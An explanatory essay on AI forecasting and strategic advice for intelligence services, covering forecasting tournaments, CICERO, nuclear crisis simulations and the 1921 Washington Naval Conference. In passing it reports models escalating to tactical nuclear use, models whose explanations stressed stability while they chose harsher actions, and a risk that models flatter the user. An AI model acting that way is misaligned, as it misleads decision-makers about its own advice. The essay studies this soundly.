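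Half of the test's questions come with a hint, the price from a prediction market where people bet on the same event. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the price, the test's own baseline models scored 51.5, close to the score for answering 50% to every question. Those models lack the tools of the specialised systems, so the best AI would presumably beat that score without the price. Still, an intelligence service can't learn a general staff's secret plans from a betting market.

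The FutureEval tournaments allow a fairer comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one forecast and those of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on separate questions, into another. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

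| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave 57 per cent to the right answer where the professionals gave 70. A score of −0.26 means a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the bots may be slightly ahead or slightly behind. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots did not help.

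AI has done better still in open competition. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. De Neufville, writing while the Cup was still under way, compared such results to exhibition matches. Winning in a large field takes some luck as well as skill, and one season is too little evidence to tell how much each contributed.

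*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but the claim comes without a record that others could check, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

Overall, the public results show that AI matches the best human forecasters in accuracy, but they don't show the clear and repeated lead over the best human teams on the same questions that superhuman accuracy would require. AI can already make forecasts faster and in greater numbers than people can, which matters to an intelligence service that wants new estimates on 5,000 questions every morning.

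### What changes in intelligence work

Leaders seldom ask questions whose answers can be scored for accuracy. They ask whether a regime is "stable" or a general "reliable", and the answers are often just as vague. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Even among the Canadian forecasts, about 16 per cent were worded too vaguely to turn into numbers, and about a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome.

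Vagueness also makes it hard to compare methods. When researchers compared a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies with ordinary intelligence reports, readers had to guess the probability each report implied, and their guesses closely followed their own opinions, according to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. A language model can propose more precise questions, but someone still has to decide whether they address what the leader cares about.

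Rare events are a more serious problem. A hundred questions about mobilisations that each have a 5 per cent chance will include about five mobilisations, too few to show whether a system can predict them. Favouring the status quo helps in a tournament, but it produces bad forecasts in the one quarter when the status quo ends. Forecasts about AI itself illustrate the risk. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous prize problems in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

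Tournament questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, mostly involve no deception, but an army preparing an attack may well plant false clues. Suppose the hospital orders in the earlier example appear before 40 per cent of mobilisations and in 5 per cent of quiet quarters, a ratio of eight to one. If the neighbour learns of the method and places decoy orders in another 15 per cent of quiet quarters, the orders become only twice as likely before a mobilisation as in a quiet quarter, and the AI's estimate of the chance of mobilisation drops from 72 per cent to 39. A secret system is less exposed to such decoys, so secrecy protects its accuracy as well as its owner's advantage.

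With secret evidence, AI systems could do better or worse than they do in public tournaments. A system with access to intercepts would have information that no tournament bot has, but so would the human analysts in the same building. Intercepts are also fragmentary and full of code names, unlike the news articles that public systems search. Tournament scores therefore don't show how much a system would improve a well-informed desk officer's forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that their system was less accurate than the betting markets on difficult questions, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the markets alone. An AI forecaster can be useful even to people who forecast more accurately, provided that its errors differ from theirs.

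Leaders also need forecasts that depend on their own choices, such as whether a neighbouring country will mobilise if they send it a private warning. Mandel and Barnes did not score these conditional forecasts, which made up 15 per cent of the judgments they collected. AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought it had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

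Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a leader who is deciding whether to send a warning. Leaders may tend to send warnings when war already looks likely, so warnings and mobilisations will occur together even if warnings make mobilisation less likely. The leader needs to know what the warning itself would change, but each crisis happens only once, so nobody can observe it both with and without the warning. Researchers have therefore turned to games, which they can replay.

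### What a hidden system would have to show

Matching the best public systems would give a government little advantage, because its rivals can buy those systems too. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. To provide an advantage, a hidden system would have to beat both public AI and a strong team of analysts with the same secret evidence. It would have to do so without using a market price, on the questions leaders ask, including conditional questions and questions about rare events.

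Questions about past events are a poor test of AI forecasting, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training or its search may return an article written after the event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for live tests of systems that search the open web, and a careful intelligence service would want such tests before trusting its own system.

Live tests take time. The spring FutureEval result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 99 questions, which implies that scores on single questions typically differed from the average by about 18 points. With that much variation, a test would need about 100 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points (the system saying about 74 per cent where the professionals say 70), and about 650 to detect a lead of 2 points. The Canadian analysts produced some 220 scorable forecasts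 a year, so a 650-question test would take them about three years. An intelligence service could shorten this by putting more questions to its analysts, but if its lead over rivals lasts only months, it may have to rely on the system before knowing how good the system is.

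## How good is AI at planning diplomacy and strategy?

AI systems can beat most people at negotiation games and quickly write a plausible plan for a crisis. In public tests, a language model's advice can change sharply when someone adds a deadline or a third option, or swaps one country for another. These tests do not show whether AI gives better strategic advice than experienced diplomats and officers, mainly because strategy is much harder to score than forecasting.

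### Four tasks in one piece of advice

The leader in the earlier example, whose neighbour may be about to mobilise, needs help with four tasks. The first is working out what the neighbour's government wants, what it fears, and the least it would accept to keep its army at home. The second is listing options, including some the leader hasn't thought of, such as a quiet offer through a third country. The third is predicting how the neighbour would respond to each option, how the leader would answer, and so on for several moves. The fourth is drafting the message or conducting the talks. An AI system can be strong at one of these tasks and weak at another.

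A hypothetical negotiation shows how much modelling the other side can be worth on its own. A government wants to rent an airfield that is worth 100 million dollars a year to it. It knows only that the owner's minimum rent is between 40 and 100 million, with every figure equally likely. If it can make only one offer, its best choice is 70 million. The owner would accept half the time, leaving the government with a gain of 30 million, or 15 million on average. If an AI system could work out the owner's minimum exactly, the government would offer that amount and its average gain would double to 30 million. Learning only whether the minimum is above or below 70 million would raise the average to 18.75 million. Real owners bluff and bargain over several rounds, but a rough idea of their minimum is still valuable.

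### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

The best-known attempt to combine these tasks is CICERO, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe before the First World War. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and their promises are not binding. Then they all submit their orders at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so everyone needs allies and has reasons to betray them.

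*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how CICERO joined a planning module to a language model. The planner predicts each other player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chooses CICERO's best moves in response. Before CICERO writes to a player, the planner also picks, from the moves that player might plausibly make, the one that would help CICERO most. The language model uses the moves planned for CICERO and for that player to write a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would be strategically harmful. The planner runs again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message.

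CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than double the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. An earlier result from the same research matters more for real diplomacy, because it showed that calculation was not enough without a good model of how people behave. A program that learned only by playing against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but did badly against several people because its play did not fit what potential allies expected. Meta therefore penalised CICERO's planner in training for playing too differently from humans.

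Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, independently tested CICERO in 24 games, and it won 20. That win count overstates its skill, because copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had an equal chance of winning, CICERO would have won about 14 games on average. It would have won 20 or more by luck only about one time in a hundred, so its strategic skill was probably real.

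CICERO was much weaker at persuasion. The researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before talking, to see whether messages changed their minds. Humans succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other humans, and CICERO in 10.9 per cent. People also took 14.4 per cent of CICERO's messages for lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Yet when the researchers used software to check for broken commitments, they found that CICERO broke its commitments to people only about half as often as other people did. The players knew that a machine was taking part and became good at spotting it, so suspicion may explain some of this. But when copies of CICERO played each other, the ability to talk was worth at most about 0.2 of a supply centre on average, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of a middling country, so CICERO's wins came from its planning.

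Weak persuasion is less of a handicap than it seems for a government that wants to hide its use of AI, because the system could plan the negotiation and a human ambassador could do the talking.

Meta's other agent, Diplodocus, plays a version of the game without messages and is a good example of AI generating options. Experienced players quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) say it often abandoned areas that people would consider vital, in order to push into ones that were easier to defend. One suspected that copying its approach to alliances would improve their average results, but hated the thought of throwing away a game they might otherwise do well in. A foreign minister has even more reason to hesitate, because they face each crisis only once.

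### Negotiation by general-purpose models

CICERO needed training on 40,408 human games of Diplomacy with dialogue. The test system in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) now lets any general-purpose language model play the full game without special training. The paper also cites a 2024 test across several games in which no such model matched people and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play.

Newer studies look at how models negotiate as well as whether they win. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages between human players, including reasoning, compliments and apologies. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres. The correlation was strongest for discussing concrete moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are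 weak, and success may partly explain the use of the tactics, since more people want to talk to a player who is doing well. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, though extra training on human games brought them closer.

In the conquest game in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), people made simpler deals than AI agents did, and people's deals tended to bring them more support than they promised in return. This suggests that the models had room to improve at hard bargaining. It is weaker evidence about a system that advises a skilled negotiator, who can spot a one-sided deal without help.

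### Language models in simulated crises

Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises that are closer to real decisions. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had off-the-shelf models play national governments and scored how far each one escalated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls this the closest precedent for its own design. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), several of the models tended to escalate. Payne also summarizes a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave a US-China crisis to both national security experts and language models. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They also reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and failed to adjust to different kinds of opponent, which is a serious fault in a system meant to model a particular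 rival.

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

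The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. A leader looking for a way out of a crisis may need those options. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have contributed, because it ended with a winner and a loser, whereas real leaders can often settle for something in between.

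Deadlines changed the results most. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, but won six of eight when there was one. On an escalation scale that runs to 1,000, its median peak rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900 with deadlines, a level beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Claude won all six of its games without a time limit, but only two of six with one.

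These results come from a small number of games. Claude had the best overall record, with eight wins in twelve games, but a fair coin would come up heads at least eight times in twelve tosses about one time in five. The evidence for GPT-5.2's reversal is stronger. None of its six wins came in the four open-ended games, which would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

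The games also tested how well the models predicted each other. In open-ended play, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the escalation scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers this generally accurate, but the worst errors came at the most critical moments, which limits how much a low average error would reassure a leader in a crisis. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh of twelve turns. It had noted that desperation might drive its opponent, GPT-5.2, to extreme action, yet it forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

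*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities, giving both the same briefings and choices. The four scenarios included tensions over Taiwan and over Greenland. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, close to the 17 to 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three to six options for each choice.

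Nobody knows whether the models or the students made better choices, so their disagreement is not necessarily a fault in the models. The models' explanations are more worrying, because an official who read only those could think the advice was milder than it was. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, but their explanations mostly stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reasoning about adversaries.

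### Advice that depends on the country and the menu

Long simulations are slow to run and hard to repeat. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, worked with Scale AI on a simpler test, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. In one scenario, a state declares a border treaty void and must choose between accepting the old border and sending troops to occupy the disputed land.

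When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time. No model advised China, India or Russia to use force that often. The countries did not all face the same scenarios, but the results were mostly the same when the researchers kept only the scenarios that applied to all five. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in a later set also recommended more escalation to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia.

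Such a bias could mislead an American president in two ways. The system's advice might push the president towards force, and if the system also plays Beijing in a simulation, it might predict more restraint than Beijing would show. The second danger is an inference, because the benchmark tested advice, not predictions.

The list of options also affected the advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards escalation when it had two choices, but when the researchers added a middle option, a threat of force, it mostly picked that. A staff officer who writes the list of options can therefore change the advice without changing any facts about the crisis.

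Much stronger models have replaced the 2024 models tested in the 2025 study, so its rankings are of little use now. The method is still useful because an intelligence service can give its own system the same crisis with the countries' names swapped, the deadline removed or the options rearranged, and check whether the advice changes for no good reason.

A service should test for flattery in the same way. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with the user. The service could present the same case twice, once with a note that the leader favours a blockade and once with a note that the leader opposes it. If the recommendation follows the leader's opinion, it makes the leader more confident in the decision without adding any information. None of the crisis studies described here varied the user's opinion, so they do not show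 how large the problem is in strategic advice.

### Looking several moves ahead

A program can plan several moves ahead by drawing a tree of possible actions and replies, estimating how much each side would like each ending, and working backwards. At the last branching point, it assumes that the player whose turn it is picks the ending that player likes best. It removes the other branches and repeats the process one step earlier, until it reaches the first move. Game theorists call this backward induction.

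*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) used a language model to build such trees for the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The model played each side in turn, proposed that side's actions and looked up to four moves ahead. In 60 runs, 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. But, as with forecasts of past events, the model may have reproduced the outcome from its training data.

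Errors also compound as a system plans further ahead. If it predicts each response correctly 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get four responses in a row right only 41 per cent of the time. More computing power lets it examine more possible sequences of responses, but does not make a nervous general's decisions easier to predict.

If AI overcomes this problem, the advantage could appear suddenly. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), discusses traps, which are moves that look attractive until one follows their consequences far enough. Suppose the leader moves a brigade to the border. Two moves later, this has reassured an ally, but four moves later, the neighbour has used it as a pretext to mobilise and the ally has backed away. A planner that looks only two moves ahead would recommend sending the brigade,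 while one that looks four moves ahead would advise against it. A rival with the deeper planner could also deliberately create situations in which sending the brigade looks attractive. Depending on how deep the trap is, an improvement from three moves to four might therefore matter far more than one from two to three.

### Plans for military operations

Armed forces call a possible plan a course of action. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how a military staff produces one. The officers work out what the mission requires, develop several feasible plans, test each in a war game against the enemy's likely responses, and recommend one to the commander. The researchers, who work in South Korea, propose AI tools for these stages, including a language model that interprets orders from higher headquarters.

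They stress that the plans depend on correctly predicting the enemy's course of action. If that prediction is wrong, the plans may fail however quickly the software writes them. Faster planning also makes checking the plans the bottleneck. A staff that used to compare three plans may receive fifty, and someone still has to find out which ones would leave a battalion without fuel.

Park and colleagues write that military secrecy limits public evaluations of complete systems. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't report a test against a human staff. A useful trial would give the system and a human staff the same intelligence and mission, then have judges check the plans for mistakes without knowing which plan came from which. It would also record how long officers spent correcting the machine's plans, since a plan written in ten seconds may save little time if it takes two hours to correct.

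### Why strategy is harder to score than chess

Testers can show in an afternoon that a chess program is superhuman. If it wins 60 per cent of its games, not counting draws, about 200 games are usually enough to show that it is better than its opponent. A government that faces three serious crises a year would need almost seventy years to test an AI system on as many, and by then both the system and the world would have changed. The outcome of a single crisis is weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because a good plan with a 70 per cent chance of success still fails three times in ten.

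Diplomacy also differs from chess in that people disagree about the goal, and the choice of goal can decide which behaviour looks skilful. In the two-player war game in *Age of LLM* (2026), models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. The scoring could make this apparent belligerence good play, because a victory earned three points and peace only one. If defeat earns nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning, so two evenly matched players should both keep fighting. A game that deducted points for deaths would reward different behaviour. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their benchmark, which measures models' preferences and has no correct answers.

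Feedback is also slow. A negotiator may win a concession this year that humiliates the other side and leads to war twenty years later. Simulations give faster results, but their realism is doubtful. The people and models in them don't face the consequences of a real war, and a system trained in a simulation may learn to exploit its flaws. Meta's self-taught program was superhuman against one opponent but played poorly among several people, a small example of how success in one setting can be a misleading guide to performance in another.

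If developers can't tell good strategy from bad, they will also find it hard to train a model to produce it, which affects how quickly AI can improve. Pruet and colleagues argue that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem for which success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. But they list as an open question what would let AI exceed people at strategy, courses of action and negotiation tactics. OpenAI has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, which makes this caution more persuasive.

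There are still good reasons to expect rapid gains. A single model can draw on more diplomatic history, law, economics and military doctrine than any one adviser could read. Models have also improved very quickly at other kinds of hard reasoning, including mathematics and forecasting, and some of that skill should carry over. The published crisis studies tested models that are behind the best ones available in late 2026, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

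An intelligence service could also run thousands of simulated negotiations overnight, while a human team might manage one a week. This would help it find weak points in a plan and options that people overlook, but it would not correct a mistaken view of the rival. If the simulated general backs down 80 per cent of the time and the real one would do so half the time, the estimate from 10,000 runs will be very precise but still about 30 percentage points too high.

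Some parts of strategic skill are easier to measure than the whole. Once a rival has responded, an intelligence service can score the AI system's prediction of that response. It can also compare the system's estimate of the rival's lowest acceptable offer with what the rival eventually signs, or with what an intercept later reveals. The service would still have to rely on experienced people to judge the quality of the strategic options and the choice between them, and those people often disagree.

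## Why do better judgments leave so few traces?

A rival can detect a capability through its physical effects, the people who know about it, or what its owner does with it. An advantage in analysis produces little evidence of any of these kinds, though each can still reveal it.

### Little to photograph or overhear

Better judgment leaves no physical sample that could convince doubters. The Soviet Union could not hide the radioactive debris from its first atomic bomb, which British and American aircraft sampled. Even so, some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country's monopoly had ended, and the Modern War Institute notes that it took further intelligence to persuade them. An estimate that a hostile general will back down, by contrast, is a few lines of text. The computers that produce it use electricity, but a building full of processors used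 to plan a negotiation looks much like one used to answer schoolchildren's questions. A rival may be able to work out how much computing power a state has without learning how good the resulting advice is.

The owner also avoids the risks of new collection, as long as the archive holds the answer. But if the AI finds signs that a rail yard is filling up, somebody will want a fresh look, and the neighbour may notice the aircraft or the agent. A state that lacks the right material gets no benefit. In 1921 British codebreakers could read the main American and Japanese diplomatic codes. They still learned little about that year's naval conference in Washington, because the important messages travelled on cables they could not tap, as Ferris explains in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (2015).

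Few people need to know about the advantage. A minister can tell a negotiator to hold firm at a certain figure without explaining where it came from, and AI can do the work of translators and clerks who would otherwise each see part of the secret. But the leader has to know, and may reveal the secret. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, read other countries' decoded telegrams during the London naval conference of 1930. A few years later he warned an American diplomat that the British decoded every message to and from the American embassy and had it on a minister's desk by the next morning. Ferris found that the remark spread among American officials, who took British codebreaking far more seriously before the next London conference, in 1936.

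### Ordinary actions with several explanations

Most advice leads to actions that any government might take, such as refusing a concession, waiting a week or sending a private warning, so an observer who sees the action cannot tell how good the advice behind it was. The advantage is easier to detect if the AI's best moves are strange. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy-playing program, gave up areas that experienced players thought vital. A foreign minister who did the equivalent would attract attention, especially if the move succeeded.

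To measure the benefit, a rival would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI, and nobody can rerun a crisis to find out. The comparison is easier if the rival has a long record of a ministry's decisions from before it had the AI, or can watch an ally that faces similar decisions without one.

The owner of such an advantage has much the same difficulty detecting it. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital tools can make it harder for intelligence analysts to sustain deep understanding, and that the pressure rarely shows up as immediate error. Edmondson is worried about judgment getting worse, but an improvement could be just as hard to notice from the inside.

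Even a rival that notices a run of bad results can blame luck, a gifted opponent or a spy. Suppose it puts the chance that the other side has a hidden AI system at 10 per cent, and such a system would raise that side's chance of winning a negotiation from 50 to 60 per cent. After losing one negotiation, the rival should raise its estimate only to about 12 per cent. A spy is also easier to investigate than a hidden AI system, because there are suspects, such as a clerk in debt or a talkative envoy. The wrong explanation can still hurt the AI's owner, because a rival that suspects a spy or a broken cipher may arrest people and change its codes, cutting off real sources of the owner's that had nothing to do with the AI.

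### The Washington Naval Conference

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is a good test of these reasons because historians can now compare what the Americans secretly knew with what everyone else saw. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and scrap many of those they had. The remaining American, British and Japanese fleets would be in the ratio 10:10:6. The Japanese delegation, led by Admiral Baron Kato, accepted the principle but wanted 10:7 with the United States.

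Japan would have 350,000 tons of capital ships for every 500,000 American tons under its own proposal, and 300,000 under Hughes's. According to Ferris, naval officers on both sides thought this difference would affect, and perhaps decide, whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

Hughes had help from a secret codebreaking bureau that Herbert Yardley, a former railway telegraph operator, ran from a house in New York. It later became famous as the American Black Chamber. According to NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the State and War Departments paid for the bureau, the staff received wages in cash, and a front company sold commercial code books to the public. Telegraph companies supplied copies of foreign telegrams. During the conference, Yardley and a staff of fourteen worked nights and weekends and produced several thousand translations.

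On 28 November, Tokyo sent Kato the telegram that Yardley considered the most important the bureau ever handled. The bureau had decoded it by 2 December. The NSA's article summarises it as permission to accept 10:6 if pressed, but *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) describes a series of fallback positions. Kato was to avoid a clash with the Americans and British and aim for 10:7, then fall back to 10:6.5. The next position was 10:6, provided that Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and that the powers limited their fortifications in the Pacific. Tokyo wanted to avoid Hughes's original 10:6, without those conditions, if it could.

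Markle's account makes it possible to set the public events beside the decoded cables.

| Date in 1921 | What happened in the open or across the table | What the decoded cables showed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Hughes proposes 10:10:6 | In October, Tokyo was ready to consider cuts if it kept a "proper ratio" and the Pacific stayed much as it was |
| 17 November | Kato tells reporters that 10:7 is absolutely necessary, then a few hours later asks for slightly more than 60 per cent | The demand for 10:7 came from the delegation in Washington, not from Tokyo |
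| 2 December | Kato tells Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that Japan needs 10:7 and that Tokyo supports this | Tokyo has given Kato a list of fallback positions |
| 15 December | The three powers settle on 10:6, Japan keeps the *Mutsu*, and they agree not to add to many of their Pacific fortifications | Tokyo has dropped 10:7 and wants the fortifications agreement to calm opinion at home |

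Hughes gave up little in the fortifications agreement, because leading senators had already advised the American delegation that Congress would not pay for large new bases in the Pacific. The final treaty also covered France and Italy, in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

The NSA credits Yardley's bureau with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan. Ferris is more doubtful, in a history the NSA also published. The Americans and British both wanted a 10:6 ratio and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* guessed how far Japan would go. Markle concludes that the cables mainly confirmed Hughes's existing plan.

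The dates support the sceptics. In a November telegram that the US State Department later published, Hughes quoted Kato's remark about 60 per cent and told Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, that 10:6 was essential. The bureau had not yet decoded Tokyo's fallback positions. Warren was meanwhile reaching the same conclusion by talking to people. He advised on 23 November that there was no reason to make great concessions, and reported in December that the emperor's advisers understood that Japan would not insist on 70 per cent.

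The decoded cables probably gave Hughes the confidence to wait. Ferris describes their value as the knowledge that Japan would give in if the Americans held their position. The cables also showed that Tokyo had been steering Japanese newspapers and foreign correspondents to support 10:7, so Hughes could give less weight to public anger in Japan.

This is partly why the Japanese had so little to detect. Hughes asked for a 10:6 ratio on the first day and kept asking for it after reading Tokyo's instructions. A sudden change of position on 3 December might have made Kato wonder why. Keeping the same position looked like stubbornness, for which the Americans had good public reasons.

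Critics in Japan explained the agreement in ways that did not involve codebreaking. According to the New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921), two newspapers called it a surrender and attacked their own government. The *Kokumin Shimbun* saw an American plan to overpower Japan later, and the *Yorozu Choho* saw a long-standing scheme for Anglo-Saxon domination of Asia. The result was public. Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, a report from Washington on 14 December, said that Japan had accepted the ratio and that Kato had pleaded to keep the *Mutsu*.

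### How the secret came out

The secret lasted about ten years, until Yardley revealed it himself. In 1929 the new secretary of state, Henry Stimson, cut off the bureau's funding. Yardley could not find steady work in the Depression and failed to get a loan from a former colleague. In 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described the work on the Japanese cables. The State Department gave the press evasive answers and the War Department denied that the bureau had existed, but an army officer who privately reviewed the book found that its basic facts were correct.

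There had been a few earlier traces. Hughes had written Yardley a letter of commendation, and in 1923 the army awarded Yardley a medal, though the citation mentioned only his wartime service. In 1931 a Japanese diplomat in Latvia told an American attaché that Japan had suspected someone was reading some of its messages, and that he could not understand why Yardley had confirmed it.

Exposing the bureau's codebreaking did serious harm. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, writes that the American and British codebreaking services never trusted Yardley again. Japanese critics blamed their Foreign Ministry for failing to protect its messages, and one newspaper compared the bureau's work to steaming open people's letters. Ferris argues that the publicity discredited the naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had signed them, and so contributed to the political crisis that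 led Japan towards the Pacific War. Many other things pushed Japan in that direction, but the revelation may have harmed the United States more than a gain of half a point or a point in a naval ratio helped it.

### If an AI had worked out the same limit

An AI system in 1921 could have found a good deal of evidence without intercepting any messages. Newspapers had printed Kato's remark about 60 per cent. Japan was spending as much as a third of its national budget on warships, so Tokyo had a strong reason to want a treaty. Hughes argued in his telegram that on existing strength, counting partly built ships, the ratio would be nearer 10:5 than 10:6. Anyone with the shipyard figures could see that Japan might do worse in an arms race than under Hughes's proposal. Kato made the same point to Tokyo in a secret cable of 1 December.

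Some of the public evidence was misleading. An AI that read the Japanese press would have found a campaign for 10:7 that the government had partly organised. It might have discounted the campaign, as Warren did after learning that one newspaper's demand had come from the delegation in Washington. But an estimate based on such material would have been less certain than one based on Tokyo's own instructions.

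The difference between an AI's estimate and the decoded cable could have changed what Hughes did. Suppose that Japan would certainly have accepted 10:6.5, and that, compared with that ratio, 10:6 was worth one unit more to the United States and a collapse of the conference four units less. If Japan's refusal would have meant collapse, holding out for 10:6 was worthwhile only if Japan was more than 80 per cent likely to give way. An estimate of 75 per cent would have favoured settling for 10:6.5, while the decoded cable might have raised the figure above 90. In practice, Hughes could have held firm for a week, watched Kato and compromised later, so a good estimate might have been enough.

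Secrecy would have been much easier with an AI. The bureau depended on telegraph companies to hand over messages, and Markle notes that intercepting them broke federal law. An AI that worked from newspapers and naval budgets would not have needed the companies' help or broken that law, and Tokyo could not have stopped it by changing ciphers. A disgruntled employee would also have had less to sell. Yardley could describe Tokyo's secret instructions, but someone who leaked the AI's work could show only that a machine had made a good guess. The Japanese government could have replied that the *New York Times* had made a good guess too, and its liberals would have been less embarrassed.

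That reply also shows the weakness of the method. If a newspaper could guess Japan's limit, an AI that inferred it would have given Hughes little that Britain or a careful reader lacked. Inference from public evidence is most valuable when few others can do it because the evidence is scattered or hard to interpret. A rival with a good AI could also use it to find out what its own public statements give away, and then change them.

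### From good analysis to good outcomes

Good advice helps only if a leader accepts it. *Missing Intelligence*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how little leaders accepted such advice in the American and Israeli war with Iran. The US and Israel had excellent intelligence on Iran. The CIA reportedly located the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the opening strikes killed him and an estimated 40 officials.

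The CIA had reportedly warned a few weeks earlier that hardliners could replace Khamenei, and its director reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical". The White House expected a quick victory anyway. RUSI also argues that the White House played down the risk that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. An administration that expected heavy retaliation in the region would probably have moved more missile defences to the Gulf states first.

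Much of this comes from leaks, and officials often leak to show that they were right. RUSI was also writing during a ceasefire, before anyone could know how the war would turn out. Still, if the account is broadly correct, an outsider who judged American analysis by American decisions would have seriously underrated the analysis. RUSI considers it often futile to link a particular piece of intelligence to a particular decision, because domestic politics, allies, the news and instinct also influence decisions. The leaks also suggest a risk of exposure for anyone with a covert lead, since analysts whose advice is ignored have a motive to tell the press how good it was.

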